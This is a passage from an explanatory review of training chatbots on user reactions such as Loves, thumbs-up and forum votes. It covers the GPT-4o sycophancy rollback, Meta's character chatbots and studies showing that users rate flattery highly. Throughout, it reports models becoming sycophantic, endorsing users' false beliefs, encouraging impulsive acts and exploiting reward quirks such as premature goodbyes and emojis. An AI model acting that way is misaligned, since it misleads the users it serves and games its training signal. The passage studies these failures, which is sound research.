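A 28% rise means about 280 more Loves per million messages. The smaller gain has a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 18.7%, but this calculation treats every prompt as independent, and one user may send many. An interval that accounted for this would probably be wider and could include zero.

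The researchers describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward mean little because training determines only the differences between rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original version's answer roughly 56% of the time. That is a moderate loss by the standard of annotators, whose authority Han and colleagues question.

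The Love-trained models learned to say goodbye too early. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a Love, most likely because people both exchange goodbyes and leave hearts at the end of a conversation. The stage of the conversation is therefore a confounder, much like posting time on a forum. In one case, a model replied to a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat and wishing the user a wonderful day. The version with the largest weight sometimes said "bye" turn after turn, and both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

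However, farewells probably explain little of the 28% gain. If a "bye" doubled a message's chance of a Love, raising the share of messages with a "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% would lift the overall rate by only about 2%. Han and colleagues think most of the gain came from a more cheerful tone, and the largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Shorter conversations could also have contributed, because the rate is per message and rises if conversations have fewer messages but end with the same number of Loves.

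### Thumbs-up at OpenAI

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

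OpenAI later gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

For example, suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while a reward trained on thumbs scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If training uses a weighted average of the two, the frank answer scores higher as long as thumbs have less than a third of the weight. Just above a third, the flattering answer scores higher, so a small increase in the weight on thumbs can reverse the model's behaviour even though neither reward has changed.

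The case is weaker evidence against thumbs data than people often assume, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also said the thumbs signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, called including thumbs-up data at all "risky".

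Before releasing the update, OpenAI gave it to a small group of users and measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and their usage. The results were good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because users liked it. The tests failed to reveal the problem. They relied partly on the same kind of user reaction as the training, so they were likely to miss any fault that users enjoyed.

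### Why Meta's character chatbots rely on annotators

Another team at Meta reached a more cautious conclusion than Han and colleagues. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried predicting user signals such as thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They found these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning, so they used them only to help choose training examples and took the main reward from annotators' comparisons.

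Users tend not to reward a clarifying question but do reward the final answer, so the model trained on thumbs reactions favoured long replies over questions that might have led to better ones. Users also gave thumbs-up at the end of conversations, amid thanks and good wishes. The models gave too much weight to whether the user was already happy before the latest reply. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions by recognising the use without judging the reply.

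The last problem is that a chat reaction usually concerns a single reply, with no second reply to the same prompt for comparison. On a forum, within-thread pairs solve this problem. To test whether it matters, Han and colleagues took an existing set of annotated pairs, kept one reply from each pair at random, and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on pairs. But random selection made the label independent of the prompt. In real reactions, the prompt's topic can predict the label, so the loss of accuracy may be larger.

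Seven of the eight chatbot versions that Nie and colleagues released to the public increased engagement, by as much as 19.4% on one measure. The other version lowered one engagement measure by 2.9%, even though a reward model gave it a 70.7% win rate over its predecessor on user conversations. The team now treats win rates above 65% as a warning. These results show that annotators' labels can produce a chatbot that people use more, but not that people are better off, because engagement is itself a user reaction.

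### When the rater is the person being flattered

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used three experiments with 2,405 people to measure the gap between what people rate highly and what serves them. A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues describes a live experiment in which 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot took the user's side and the other did not.

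People who had talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality. They also became 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. A thumbs-up would have recorded only the higher quality rating. People stated their intentions just after the chat, so it is unclear how many fewer actually apologised.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, had rated. A classifier flagged those in which Claude might have distorted the user's beliefs, made moral judgments for the user or taken over personal decisions. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

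Ratings were well below average in conversations with signs that users had acted on Claude's words or judgments against their own values, and users often expressed regret in these conversations. Ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Users can mark down a harm only if they notice it. The study is observational, so it cannot show how the same users would have rated a different answer.

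None of this transfers directly to public votes, because a forum voter is usually not the person being replied to. Cheng and colleagues used votes to check AI models for flattery. They selected 2,000 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and the community votes on who was wrong, and included only posts where the verdict went against the poster. Eleven AI models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases on average. The community's verdict is not necessarily correct, but it shows that strangers will vote for a reply that its recipient would dislike.

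Voters can still reward agreement with their own opinions, which is a different bias. Labels from the original poster, such as an accepted answer on Stack Exchange or a delta on r/changemyview, are the most like chat reactions. Deltas are somewhat protected against flattery because posters award them to replies that change their minds.

### What people say they want in a feed

A larger study, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), compared reactions with considered preferences among 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw the two sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted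 to see more like it. Because the study did not assign users to either feed, it audited the two rankings but did not test their long-term effects.

Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, a tiny difference, but they rated the engagement-ranked political tweets 0.18 lower. If ratings followed a normal distribution with the same spread in both feeds, users would rate a random political tweet from the engagement feed above one from the chronological feed about 45% of the time. Labeling the engagement-feed tweet as the preferred one would therefore be slightly less accurate than choosing at random.

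The engagement ranking also selected angrier tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference, anger and hostility fell. But stated preferences have biases too. The decrease came largely from dropping tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

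Economists often trust what people do more than what they say, since survey answers may not predict behaviour and respondents may try to please the researcher. On this view, Twitter users who say they dislike angry political posts but keep reading them have shown that they want them. The audit cannot rule out this interpretation, but it does show that stated preferences and behaviour differ, so a developer has to choose between them or combine them.

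Twitter's ranking used ten kinds of engagement, among them replying and lingering on a tweet, so its failure may not be the fault of likes. Epstein and colleagues compared different reactions. They asked people about their basic values, such as tradition or care for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. The table shows the average rank correlation between a person's own values and those in the posts that drew each reaction:

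| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People seem to like and repost what fits their values, but often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, which would be about 65 of the 961, so the last row is uncertain. Still, the pattern gives some support for using upvotes, the closest equivalent of likes, as preference labels, and some reason to distrust labels based on the number of replies. Gao and colleagues used both kinds of label in their Reddit data.

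### How training enlarges a small bias

A slight preference for agreement in the labels can become a strong habit in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show why. In their idealised model of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. In the simplest case, where all answers that agree with a user's false belief get one reward and all others get another,

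new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × difference in reward)

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this to a reward difference of 0.49. If the original model agreed with false beliefs 30% of the time, training would raise this to 41% at β = 1 and 75% at β = 4. A model that almost never agreed with false beliefs would change little, because training would have hardly any agreeing answers to promote.

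Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. In the example, this penalty is 0.49 and keeps agreement at 30%. The method requires a way to tell when the user is wrong. Otherwise, the penalty will also discourage agreement with users who are right.

Existing reward models have this bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on questions where the user suggests an answer. When a model would otherwise have judged a question correctly, a wrong suggestion changed its choice in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The researchers then tried to remove the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes agreement from disagreement. This lowered one model's rate on one test from 36.5% to 16.0%, but raised another's rate on school mathematics from 75.6%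 to 88.7%.

Replacing human raters with a language model does not necessarily prevent a reward model from favoring sycophancy. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the choices of Gemma, Google's language model, which was instructed to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The principles discourage sycophancy, yet the fitted reward gave it a positive weight. The proposed remedy is to forbid positive weights on features that a developer has listed as undesirable.

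### Causal remedies and the problem of length

Several other remedies try to make a reward depend only on features that cause a reply to be good. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) requires the reward to stay the same when irrelevant features of a reply change. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds two kinds of artificial reply pairs to the training data to counter reward models' bias towards length or formatting. Some pairs differ in a single real quality, such as accuracy, and are labelled in favour of the better reply. Others differ mainly in incidental features and are labelled as ties. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) rewards replies from which a model can work out what the prompt was asking for. This raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.6% for a model with 9 billion parameters. A simpler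 precaution is to average several reward models, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that this reduces the exploitation of faulty rewards without eliminating it.

All the causal methods require a decision about which features count as quality, and votes cannot settle it. For example, labeling a long and a short version of a text as tied removes a bias if longer texts won only because they were posted later, as may have happened in *LitBench*, but it removes a real preference if readers enjoy length. Srivastava and colleagues let a language model choose the relevant qualities, so their correction partly replaces the raters' standard of quality with the model's.

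Amusement raises the same question. If quality means what readers would favour, an upvote for a joke is a valid label. A developer would want that label for a comic writing assistant but not for a medical assistant, even if many readers found the joke funny.

Correcting the reward may not remove the behaviour. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the replies before their reward model scored them, so that emojis could not directly raise the score. The chatbot's average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team concluded that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the training conversations, and began cleaning those turns as well.
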